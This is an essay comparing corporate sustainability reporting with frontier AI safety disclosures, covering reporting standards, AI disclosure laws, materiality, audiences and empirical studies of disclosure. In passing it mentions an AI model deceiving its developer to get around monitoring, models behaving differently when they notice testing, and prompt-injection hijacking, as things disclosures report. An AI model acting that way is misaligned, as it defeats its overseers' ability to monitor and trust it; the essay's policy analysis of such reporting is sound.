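# Lessons from sustainability reporting for the design of frontier AI safety disclosures

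## What sustainability reports and AI safety disclosures are

A sustainability report is a company's published account of its environmental, social and governance (ESG) effects and risks, such as how much carbon it emits, how many of its workers get hurt, and which of its directors is responsible for these matters. Most of the world's largest companies now produce one, either in the annual report or as a separate document. AI safety disclosures are much newer. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, publish them to describe the dangers of those models and what they have done about them. These dangers include whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into the computers that run a power grid, or escape its developer's control.

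In sustainability reports and AI safety disclosures, a company describes itself to people who cannot observe its operations directly. Companies have written sustainability reports for about three decades, long enough for researchers to measure which ones gave readers useful information. The first American laws on AI safety disclosure date from 2025 and 2026, and regulators are still working out the details.

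### How sustainability reporting grew

The oldest standards still in wide use come from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which a coalition of investors and environmental groups helped to found in Boston in 1997. Organisations of any size, in any country, may follow them. A company that follows them reports its significant effects on the economy, the environment and people, whether or not those effects also affect its profits. The report is written for anyone with an interest, including employees, neighbours, campaigners, governments and shareholders.

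CDP, a London charity that began in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends large companies a questionnaire every year on behalf of investors. The questionnaire covers greenhouse gas emissions and climate plans, and now also water and forests. CDP then grades the answers. No law requires a company to reply to CDP, but refusing is awkward when the company's own shareholders have signed the request.

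The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American nonprofit founded in 2011, designed its standards for investors. They list the few ESG matters likely to affect a company's finances in each of 77 industries. For example, airlines report on fuel and accidents, while software companies report on data security and the electricity their servers use. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015. The TCFD also focused on the needs of investors, lenders and insurers, but it covered only climate. In 2017 it recommended that companies explain how climate change and the policies against it could affect their business, under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets.

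None of this made reports easy to compare. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019) reviews the research on the subject (CSR is corporate social responsibility, an older name for much the same field). It cites SASB's findings that 83% of companies registered with the US securities regulator disclosed some sustainability information in their filings, and that about half of registrants supplied fairly generic or boilerplate text. SASB had standards to promote, so the second figure deserves some caution, but investors also complained about the lack of comparable information.

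The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting rules most countries outside the United States use, proposed a single global approach to sustainability reporting in 2020 and set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) a year later. The ISSB took over SASB's industry standards, built on the TCFD's four headings, and in 2023 issued two standards, one general and one on climate. A company that follows them reports the sustainability risks and opportunities that could affect its cash flow or cost of capital. Companies have to follow the standards only in countries that have adopted them.

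The European Union made sustainability reporting mandatory through a 2014 directive, which required companies with more than 500 employees to publish "non-financial and diversity information" from 2017 on. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) replaced it in 2022. A detailed rulebook that goes with the CSRD, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), covers topics from emissions to the treatment of suppliers' workers. Companies under the CSRD must report both how sustainability matters affect them and how they affect society and the environment. The EU has since reduced the number of companies that must comply.

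Sustainability reporting serves two different purposes. Christensen and colleagues describe a spectrum. At one end, regulators want to "give investors what they want", and at the other, they want to "drive change" by exposing companies to public scrutiny. SASB, the TCFD and the ISSB are near the first end, GRI and the EU are near the second, and CDP is somewhere between, since it asks companies environmental questions on behalf of shareholders. Christensen and colleagues add that the two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. Some investors care about more than money, and campaigners read what companies write for investors.

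### What frontier developers publish

AI safety disclosure also began as a voluntary practice. The UK government encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed practices such policies might include. Developers now produce five main kinds of document, though they use different names for them and sometimes combine two kinds in one document.

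The most general disclosure is the safety framework, a standing document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it will then do. A typical commitment is that if tests show a model could give a novice real help toward a biological weapon, the company will not release that model until certain safeguards are in place. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, compared eight companies and named frameworks from five of them: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The other three companies were Chinese. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer,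 with sections on how the company identifies risks, how it analyses them and which it will accept.

A system card, or model card, accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. It reports results rather than the promises found in the framework. For example, it may report how often the model completed a hacking exercise, or whether it behaved differently when it seemed to notice that it was being tested. Some system cards are well over a hundred pages long.

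SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Little of this information concerns risk. Only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took to follow their own framework. A developer may include all this in its system card, which then counts as the transparency report.

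Developers send incident notices to governments, not to the public, when something has gone badly wrong. SB 53 defines four such cases. One is the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is harmed. Through the state's reporting mechanism, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The public gets anonymous, aggregated information once a year, beginning in January 2027.

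The last kind of disclosure is the risk report, in which a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptable and gives its evidence. Some risk reports cover one model, and others cover every model the company runs, including those it has not released. The EU has its own version, the Safety and Security Model Report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the developer must explain why it judged the risks acceptable and under what circumstances that judgement would no longer hold. It must also supply five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the scores for themselves. The developer sends the full report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and outsiders see at most a summary.

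The readers are therefore varied. Officials receive the fullest documents, while businesses that build products on a model, academic researchers, journalists and nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute rely on what the company publishes on its website.

### The rules as of December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers must issue transparency reports and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious incidents. SB 53 was the first state statute to target frontier AI specifically, as the Future of Privacy Forum explained in *California's SB 53*.

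Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording, but before a large developer may operate a frontier model in the state, it must also file a disclosure statement, including the names of its main owners, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

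Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces much of it to the California and New York laws. It is the only one of the three that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that duty and the duty to publish a framework don't begin until 2028.

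The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that a company can use to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter and Meta is not listed (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories with the most advanced models give the AI Office their safety frameworks and Model Reports and report serious incidents to it.

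These texts resemble one another and what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, including the Seoul commitments, which twenty AI companies have signed. Four duties appear in all nine: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Bills that would have required much more than industry practice failed, while the modest ones became law. The texts differ more in which dangers they cover. The American laws cover mass casualties and enormous property damage, while the EU's rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

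### Developer A and four shared terms

Developer A is an invented company with two models. Anyone can pay to use its flagship model, while only its own staff use the second, stronger model, to write code and run experiments. The company publishes a safety framework and released a system card with the flagship. It is a useful example because the vocabulary of sustainability reporting applies to it with little change.

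Materiality is the test of whether information is important enough that a company must report it. Information is financially material if it could influence the decisions of investors and lenders, and it has impact materiality if it concerns significant effects of the company on people, society or the environment. A rule of double materiality requires a company to report whatever passes either test. For a brewery that draws its water from a shrinking aquifer, the shortage is financially material if it could close the plant. It has impact materiality if the neighbours' wells are running dry, even if the brewery has drilled deep enough to keep operating. Similarly, if Developer A finds that its flagship model gives amateurs real help in growing a dangerous virus, the finding has impact materiality whatever it does to the company's value. The American AI laws lean heavily towards impact materiality.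 They define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage to property, and the New York State Senate text adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage.

Leuz (2019), in *Economic Analysis of Widespread Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards*, points out that it is harder in sustainability reporting than in financial reporting to determine what is material to whom, because there are so many possible readers and the link between a social issue and a company's finances is often unclear. The usual remedy is to aim for decision-useful information, which is information that could change what an identified reader decides. For example, Developer A's virus result might lead a health ministry to demand stronger safeguards, while the news that the flagship now supports four more languages probably would not.

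Two reports are comparable when the differences between them reflect differences between the companies rather than in how they measured. If one steelmaker counts the emissions from the electricity it buys and another leaves them out, the second looks cleaner even if it is not. Similarly, one AI developer might report that its flagship model solved 20% of a set of hacking problems with one try at each, while a rival reports 45% with ten tries. A reader cannot tell from these numbers which model is better at hacking. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form, which makes the numbers quicker to put side by side but does not standardize the number of tries. Leuz reads the accounting research as showing that even a common, well-enforced standard does not make reports fully comparable, because any standard leaves companies some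 discretion, and companies with different incentives use it differently.

Assurance is an independent party's stated conclusion on whether a report is reliable. In limited assurance, the checker concludes only that nothing appeared to be wrong. Reasonable assurance requires more work and concludes that the report is right. For example, an accounting firm might trace a retailer's emissions total back to its fuel and electricity bills. For Developer A, an outside firm might compare the scores in the system card with the original test logs. AI developers also hire outsiders to test the model afresh, which people often call evaluation. This differs from assurance because an evaluator can find that a model is dangerous without learning whether the company's report was honest.

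Selective reporting means publishing favourable information while leaving out unfavourable information of the same kind. A clothing company does this when it publishes injury rates only for the factories where they fell. Developer A would do it if it ran six tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons and published only the four with reassuring results.

If the system card covered only the flagship and left out the internal model, that would be a matter of the reporting boundary, which separates the activities, entities or models that a report covers from those it leaves out. It would not count as selective reporting under this definition. SB 53 sets a boundary of this kind by requiring a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so Developer A does not have to publish one for its stronger model. If Developer A counts as a large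 developer, its published framework must describe how it handles risks from internal use, and it must send the Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of its assessments of those risks. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Unless Developer A discloses more voluntarily, the public can therefore read very little about the stronger model, despite having a great deal of information about the weaker one.

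### Why compare them, and where the comparison fails

A frontier AI developer knows how its internal model behaved in testing. Legislators, customers and biosecurity researchers do not, and they have few ways to find out except by asking. Similarly, the operator of a chemical plant knows more about its emissions than the people living downwind. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for reporting on this gap. It argues that managing the risks of frontier AI requires up-to-date, reliable information, that developers have much of this information, and that policymakers could write better-targeted rules if they received it.

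In AI safety disclosure, the company that holds the information also chooses the tests, runs them and words the findings. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this division of labour as the logic of California's SB 53. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, it argues, so they should design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies should have the power to verify their claims. Sustainability reporting has also long relied on self-description, often with less verification, and its habitual weakness is text that complies with a standard without informing the reader. California's legislators had noticed a similar problem in AI by the time they passed SB 53. In the law's findings, as reproduced in AGORA, they credit the major developers with publishing frameworks voluntarily but observe that "not all developers are providing reporting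 that is consistent and sufficient", much the same objection that investors had been making to sustainability reports for years.

The evidence on sustainability reporting is uneven, however. Leuz warned in 2019 that researchers struggle to separate the effects of a report from the effects of the activities it describes. Studies of mandatory reporting were rare and tended to have less favourable findings than studies of voluntary reporting, probably in part because companies that volunteer differ from those that do not. Anyone can read the reports to see what companies include and leave out, but it is harder to establish whether reporting made them behave better.

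The two systems also differ in substance. Companies report emissions in a standard unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, and can calculate them largely from fuel bills, but there is no agreed unit for the chance that a model will help someone kill fifty people. Developers instead measure stand-ins, such as scores on practice problems, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Some of the most informative details are also dangerous to publish. An exact account of how a model got past a weapons safeguard could help people trying to misuse it, so the American laws let developers redact for public safety and security as well as for trade secrets. Models change within months, so a system card can go out of date faster than an annual emissions table. Only a dozen or so companies publish anything substantial, compared with the many thousands that issue sustainability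 reports. That group is too small for the kind of large statistical studies done on sustainability reporting, though one official could read all of its reports in full.

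## Choosing the reader and the decision the disclosure serves

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied American laws that make organisations publish facts about their products or practices, and found that most describe the audience only as "the public". A rule this vague can adapt as new groups take an interest in the disclosures, but it gives report writers no particular reader to write for. Designers of AI disclosures would do better to start with a person, a decision that person has to make, and the fact that would change that decision.

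### How a report changes conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil describe an "action cycle" in which a company publishes information, readers use it to make different choices, and the company notices and changes its own behaviour. In Los Angeles County, for example, restaurants have had to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window since 1998. Diners see the grade while they are deciding where to eat, and they already know from school that a C is bad. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, kitchens got cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Most other places also inspected their restaurants but left the results in government files.

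Disclosure can fail at any step, from readers finding the information to companies interpreting their response. Americans could look up how much toxic waste each factory released, but they seldom had the figures in front of them when choosing a house. Employers had to post data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but one study found that workers understood only about 60% of what was in them. Workers who did understand the sheets often couldn't do much about them, because it is hard to change jobs or persuade a manager to buy a different solvent. Companies can also misread why their customers' behavior has changed. A cereal maker may blame a rival's advertising for falling sales when shoppers are responding to the sugar content on the label.

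Simplifying the information helps only if the reader then knows what to do. The American government's colour-coded terrorism alerts were as simple as the restaurant grades, but they came with advice such as watching for suspicious activity or keeping the radio on. When an AI developer announces that its new model has reached the "high" risk level in its safety framework, most readers are similarly unsure what to do.

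Even when readers act on a disclosure and the discloser responds, the result may not be what lawmakers wanted. Journalists named the "worst" polluters by pounds released, regardless of how harmful each chemical was, which encouraged companies to reduce the poundage rather than the danger. Similarly, if the state publishes the death rates of surgeons' patients, surgeons have a reason to avoid the sickest patients.

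The authors judged three of eight American policies highly effective: corporate financial reporting, the Los Angeles grades, and the disclosure of mortgage lending by race and income. They rated nutrition labels, toxic-release reports and the chemical data sheets moderately effective, and report cards on heart surgery and advance notice of factory closures ineffective. The highest-rated policies were generally those that had become part of the routine decisions of both readers and companies. However, the same people devised this theory and assigned the ratings, some of which are debatable. They list four studies that found the heart-surgery reports effective, and they rated toxic-release reporting moderately effective even though they thought few people used it in their decisions.

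### Where the information appears

The effect of where information is disclosed is hard to test, because a new disclosure rule usually brings out new facts as well. American mines are an exception. Their operators already had to report injuries and safety citations to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which put the records on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeat this information in their annual and quarterly financial reports, and file a separate notice whenever they received an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC.

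The new filings reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers worked. The safety gains came with a 0.9% fall in productivity. Investors reacted more strongly to the filings than to the website. When a problem appeared in both places rather than only on the website, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse, and mutual funds cut their holdings by more than twice as much after an imminent danger order.

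Format may explain part of this. The website listed the records by mine, so readers had to work out which company owned each one, while the filings presented them by company. Grewal notes in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting* that the mine researchers acknowledged this difference. Either way, the study suggests that AI developers could easily improve disclosure by repeating facts that are already public in places where people with money at stake routinely look. Shareholders of a listed developer look at the quarterly filing, and a hospital buying access to a model probably looks at the contract.

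The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act allow a comparison of delivery methods because they set different ones for water suppliers of different sizes. Every community water supplier had to produce an annual report, starting with violations from 1998. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only had to provide it on request, while larger ones had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it to them, and those with at least 100,000 also had to put it online.

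In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead examined 517 Massachusetts water suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%, according to their shorter account, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. These results seem to show that people pay more attention to reports that are mailed to them.

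National data make this doubtful. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) used records from 46,900 suppliers between 1990 and 2001, and matched suppliers above each size threshold with similar ones below it. The basic requirement to publish a report reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for the four years that could be observed. Mailing made no reliable difference. One version of the analysis found a small extra benefit from mailing and none from posting online, while another found the reverse. The 33% figure is also a little fragile, because it disappears in one test that leaves out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers. Larger suppliers may therefore account for much of the improvement.

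It isn't obvious why suppliers responded at all. Their customers could hardly go elsewhere, and people drink such a small share of their tap water that switching to bottled water would barely affect a supplier's sales. Bennear and Olmstead at first suspected political pressure. They thought it unlikely that compiling the report had taught suppliers anything, since suppliers were already reporting their violations to the state. They changed their view after the national study, which found that the response did not vary consistently with customers' income, race or politics, as it probably would have if angry customers had been responsible. Baker and colleagues think it more likely that having to report violations every year led managers to learn how to prevent them. But they had no data on what happened inside any supplier and knew customers' characteristics only as county averages, so political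 pressure remains possible. If they are right, mailing the report added little because its most important readers were the suppliers' own managers.

Competitors also read disclosures. From 2013 the UK required listed companies to include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Grewal studied companies that had already been publishing the figures by choice. After the rule, their emissions fell by 11.8% relative to those of voluntary reporters outside the UK, and their emissions per unit of revenue fell by 11.7%. A comparison with private British companies, which the rule did not cover, also showed a relative fall. Moving the figures into the annual report did not explain the change, because Grewal separately checked the companies that had already put them there.

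The change in a company's ranking did predict how much it cut its emissions. Once every listed company had to report, some that had looked good among companies that reported voluntarily looked mediocre in the larger group, and those whose ranking worsened made larger cuts. The effect was stronger in companies that saw emissions as a risk to their reputation. Companies in high-emission industries also cut more, which Grewal attributes to the prospect of a carbon tax or a similar measure.

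AI developers may respond to one another in the same way, but only if their figures mean the same thing in each report, as tonnes of carbon dioxide roughly do. Comparison could also make matters worse because, as Grewal points out, a company might ease off after learning that it was already doing more than its peers. This did not happen on average with emissions, but AI developers compete to release models quickly. One that tests its models for a month and learns that its rivals take a week might well shorten its own testing.

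### What investors do with ESG information

Sustainability reporting nominally has a large audience among investors. According to the literature review by Christensen and colleagues, one third of the money under management in the United States in 2020, or $17.1 trillion, was in investments branded as sustainable. That label does not show that anyone read a sustainability report. Grewal provides more direct evidence, citing a Bloomberg specialist's estimate that Bloomberg's CDP data gets more than 100 hits a day, which is not many for a service used throughout the financial industry. But more than 500 institutional investors have supported CDP's requests for climate information, and in 2019 a group of investors and campaigners pressed 700 companies that had not been open about their environmental record.

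Grewal cites work by Amel-Zadeh and Serafeim (2018) which suggests that investors consider emissions when valuing shares, but that they also lack comparable data on them. Investors may find it easier to blame the data than to admit they haven't looked at it. In the mining study, the safety records were free and public, yet investors still reacted more when the same facts appeared in a document they already read. A disclosure rule written for investors therefore has to make the figures comparable and put them where investors look.

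### Who could act on an AI disclosure

The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing, rates eight kinds of report by how much each of six audiences uses them. System cards and incident reports get the highest rating for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. These ratings are a general analysis, not a count of actual readers. They also don't show whether readers can get the documents. California's incident notices, for example, go only to state officials. There is no separate column for rival developers, who might be among the most attentive readers on Grewal's evidence.

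Some outsiders use AI disclosures. The Future of Life Institute relies on them for its grades, the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers reveal, and California's legislators cited the gaps in them when they passed SB 53.

The table below gives one example of a decision for each of seven plausible readers. Most of them face several.

| Reader | Decision | Fact that could change it | Do current disclosures supply it? |
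|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Whether to let a model work unsupervised in the company's email and files | How often instructions hidden in a document can hijack it | Sometimes, in system cards, but developers test in different ways |
| Insurer | How much to charge for liability cover | How often the model causes losses, and how large they are | No. Incident notices cover only the gravest events and go to officials |
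| Investor | Whether to buy or sell shares | How close the next model is to a danger threshold that would delay its release | Partly. The framework gives the threshold but not the distance to it |
| Regulator | Whether to open an investigation | Whether the developer did what its framework promised | Partly. Officials receive more than the public, but mostly in the developer's own words |
| Outside researcher | Which of the developer's findings to check | How the developer ran the test, including the number of attempts | Partly. The detail varies, and developers may redact it for security |
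| Employee | Whether to report a concern | What the company has publicly promised to do | Yes, if it has published a specific framework |
| Member of the public | Whether to support a stricter law | What the most capable models can do, including unreleased ones | Only in part, and very little about unreleased models |

Unlike most readers, employees may already know what happened inside the company. If an engineer at Developer A knows that her team skipped a test, she can check the published framework to see whether the company had promised to run it. A vague framework makes that hard to determine, even if it satisfies everyone else.

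The readers with the most bargaining power often need public disclosure least. A bank about to spend millions on a model can demand test results under a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator may be able to order the developer to produce them. Academic researchers and ordinary citizens usually have only what the developer publishes. They also have less direct influence over the developer, so a report written for them also has to be useful to the journalists, campaigners and legislators through whom they act.

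### What an insurer would want to know

Suppose Developer A, the invented company introduced earlier, wants insurance that covers up to $100 million a year in claims from businesses harmed by its flagship model. The numbers in this example are also invented. Three figures would affect the price.

One figure the insurer needs is the rate of costly mistakes. The flagship model carries out 200 million tasks a year for paying customers. If one task in 10 million leads to a claim, and the average claim is $150,000, the insurer should expect 20 claims a year, costing $3 million. If mistakes are twice as common, the expected cost doubles.

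The insurer would also ask how often attackers get past the model's safeguards. Suppose that criminals try to hijack the flagship 50,000 times a year, and that one successful attack in ten leads to a claim of $200,000. The expected cost is $1 million a year if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and $10 million if one in 100 does. In either case, a system card could accurately report that the safeguards "blocked the great majority of attacks", so that statement would not help the insurer estimate the cost.

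The remaining figure is the share of customers who receive each new version on its first day. Insurers can cope with scattered claims much more easily than with thousands of simultaneous claims caused by the same faulty update. Suppose there is a one-in-50 chance each year of a seriously faulty update. If every customer gets it at once, the losses use up the whole $100 million, which adds $2 million to the expected annual cost. If Developer A sends it to 5% of customers first and catches the fault there, the loss might be $5 million, which adds only $100,000.

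With mistakes at the original rate, the expected cost therefore ranges from $4.1 million to $15 million, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. An insurer that knows nothing about attacks or updates will probably base its price on a cost near the top of that range, so Developer A has a reason to supply its figures if they are good. California's law does not require Developer A to publish any of the three, but the insurer can ask for them on its application form and refuse to quote without answers.

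Insurance would do much less to discourage a catastrophe. A model that helped someone kill thousands of people would cost this insurer no more than a very bad software update, because either would exhaust the $100 million limit. The policy also leaves out Developer A's stronger internal model, which has no customers to make a claim. An insurer is therefore a good reader for information about ordinary failures, but a poor substitute for a public authority when the information concerns the dangers that led legislators to write these laws.

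### Readers without the power to act

Disclosure can change what a company does even when few readers can act on it. The water studies are the best evidence of this, because violations fell even though customers had no other supplier. Mortgage disclosure also worked, although few loan applicants looked at the data. Community groups and regulators looked at it for them, and Fung, Graham and Weil found that banks became highly sensitive to it when they wanted to merge, because they then had to show that they met the rules on lending to local communities. System cards could therefore influence AI companies even if, as a sceptic might object, businesses want the most capable model, few investors will sell over a worrying test result, and the public has no say in what a company releases.

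But these examples involved existing regulation. A water report lists breaches of legal limits on about 90 contaminants, and Bennear and Olmstead conclude that disclosure in this setting complements the existing rules rather than replacing them. Most of what an AI developer reports, such as a score on a hacking test, is not a breach of anything. California's law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a failure to do so is the closest equivalent to a water violation. A report that listed every such failure would give officials something to act on. It would also make managers count the failures, and counting violations may have been what helped in the case of water.

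Timing is a more serious problem. Factory-closure notices were easy to understand and went to workers who cared a great deal about them. They failed because they came only 60 days before the closure, when the company had already decided. System cards have the same weakness, since developers usually publish them when they release the model. A customer can still decide not to use it, and a critic can press for better tests next time, but neither can affect the decision to release. A reader who is supposed to influence that decision has to see the results earlier, probably in confidence. Developer A's internal model may never be released publicly, so the risk summaries officials receive are useful only if they arrive while the company can still change how it uses the model.

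## Deciding what is important enough to report

A developer that knows who will read its report still has to choose what to include. Months of testing produce thousands of results, and a reader who receives all of them may miss the few that matter. Standard-setters deal with this through materiality tests but disagree about which test to use. What gets reported also depends heavily on whether each company applies the test to itself or an outside body applies it in advance to a whole industry.

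### How the standards word the tests

The financial test comes from American securities law. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled on which facts a company may not leave out when it asks shareholders to vote. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision. Disclosing the fact must significantly change the "total mix" of available information, which excludes trivial details and anything shareholders already know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Court applied this definition to securities fraud and said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size.

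SASB adopted the Court's definition (Khan, Serafeim and Yoon, *Corporate Sustainability*, 2016). The ISSB's test covers immediate and long-term effects on the company's prospects, meaning its cash flow, access to finance and cost of capital.

GRI uses the impact test, and the ESRS use double materiality. Both count a company's potential effects as well as its actual ones. Partnership on AI, whose draft recommendations apply these standards to AI, lists the usual criteria for ranking these effects: how severe they are, how many people they affect, whether they are reversible, and how likely they are.

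Investors tend to favour the financial test because it is about their own decisions. In 2020 Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, asked companies to report in line with SASB's guidelines (Göttsche, Griffin and colleagues, *A double-edged sword*, 2025). The test also suits managers, who have a legal duty to shareholders and can leave out whatever does not affect the company's value. GRI and the EU want a broader test because a company can do serious harm to people who own none of its shares, and may never have to pay for it.

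Partnership on AI plays down the disagreement, arguing that a company can't make money for long without good relations with people and society. This may be true over several decades, but asbestos manufacturers profited for a long time before lawsuits hurt their business.

### Who applies the test

Under GRI and the ESRS, each company works out which topics are material to it. SASB did much of this work in advance. For each topic in each industry, its staff looked for evidence that investors were interested and that the topic affected companies' finances, and they adjusted for likely future effects. Working groups then commented on the drafts, and a Standards Council of specialists reviewed the results. Companies, market participants and other interested parties were each supposed to fill a third of the seats, though Göttsche and colleagues report that most members came from the financial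 side.

SASB released provisional lists of material issues for 11 sectors between July 2013 and March 2016. The list for airlines, for example, included greenhouse gases, labour practices, accident risk and competitive behaviour, but not customer privacy or waste water. Khan and colleagues matched the lists to a commercial database with 124 items on companies' social and environmental conduct, and found that only 13 of the items were material in healthcare and 32 in services.

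A company knows its own business better than a standard-setter does, but it also has reasons to judge embarrassing topics immaterial. A standard-setter has no such stake in any one company's results, although lobbyists may try to influence which topics it lists. Khan and colleagues mention that campaigners might get an environmental issue added for an industry where it hardly matters, or that employers might get an important labour issue removed. The ISSB combines the two approaches by having each company make its own assessment but requiring it to consider SASB's list of topics for its industry.

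### Whether the lists pick out what matters

If SASB chose well, companies that improve on the listed topics should do better financially than those that improve on other topics. Khan and colleagues tested this on 2,396 American companies between 1991 and 2013. They used the MSCI KLD database, which recorded which of a series of strengths and concerns each company had. They subtracted concerns from strengths to get one score for listed topics and another for unlisted ones. They then calculated how much of each score's yearly change could not be predicted from the company's sector or from changes in its size, profits and other characteristics.

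Shares of companies that had improved most on listed topics later outperformed shares of those that had improved least by 2.69 to 7.47 percentage points a year, depending on how the researchers built the portfolios. These figures allow for several standard influences on share prices. Improvement on unlisted topics made no consistent difference.

The paper itself contained some warning signs. The results were much weaker when the researchers used the whole range of scores instead of singling out the top fifth of companies, and companies in the middle fifth seem to have done slightly worse than those at the bottom. SASB also wrote its lists near the end of the period studied, when its staff could see which issues had already cost companies money. The paper discloses that Serafeim had served on SASB's Standards Council. SASB's chief executive still told the SEC that independent research from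 Harvard Business School had validated its process.

In a paper with the same main title, *Corporate Sustainability*, Luca Berchicci and Andrew King then reanalysed the data. They reproduced the original estimate but concluded that it was a statistical artifact. In Institutional Investor's *ESG and Alpha*, King explains that about 75% of companies had no change in their score on listed topics in any given year, so there were too few real improvers to fill a portfolio. The original method could still rank the unchanged companies because it compared each one with a prediction. If a company's score was predicted to fall, perhaps because scores in its sector were generally falling, the company looked like an improver when its score stayed the same. King says this tended to make companies in the dirtiest industries look more sustainable. When he and Berchicci corrected the problem, the link with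 share returns vanished, and a machine-learning search found no reliable pattern either. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* puts it more mildly, calling the connection weaker and more complicated than the earlier study had suggested.

Ahn, Patatoukas and Skiadopoulos offer another explanation in *Material ESG Alpha*. They also reproduced the original result, but found that large, profitable, slow-growing companies were more likely to improve on the listed topics, perhaps because they have the money to do so. Once they controlled for profitability and growth, the extra return disappeared. An investor could have matched the returns and the overall ESG score by picking established companies and ignoring ESG ratings.

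Investors therefore can't count on SASB's lists to beat the market, but that doesn't make the lists wrong. The Supreme Court's test is whether a reasonable investor would want to know a fact, and an investor can reasonably want to know something the share price already reflects. *Material ESG Alpha* (2023), a version of the Ahn paper, makes this argument and adds that the lists are still useful for comparing companies.

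The best remaining evidence for the lists comes from how share prices react to news. Serafeim (2022), in *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?*, found that, across 3,126 companies, prices moved only on ESG news about topics that SASB had listed for the industry. However, Haley, Shaffer and Sloan, in *Do Sustainability Reports Contain Financially Material Information?*, studied the market's reaction to American companies' sustainability reports containing SASB's own metrics, and found no compelling evidence that investors learned much from them. These results are compatible because SASB may have chosen the right topics, but investors had probably heard any important news about them before the report came out, or the report left it out. A list of AI dangers could fail in the same way if developers covered every item without adding anything new.

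### What happens to the topics left off a list

Göttsche and colleagues studied how SASB's lists affected companies' conduct. They followed 797 large American companies using scores from RepRisk, a Swiss firm that tracks reports of environmental and social incidents in the press and other outside sources. SASB published its lists sector by sector, so the researchers could compare companies whose list was already out with companies whose list was not.

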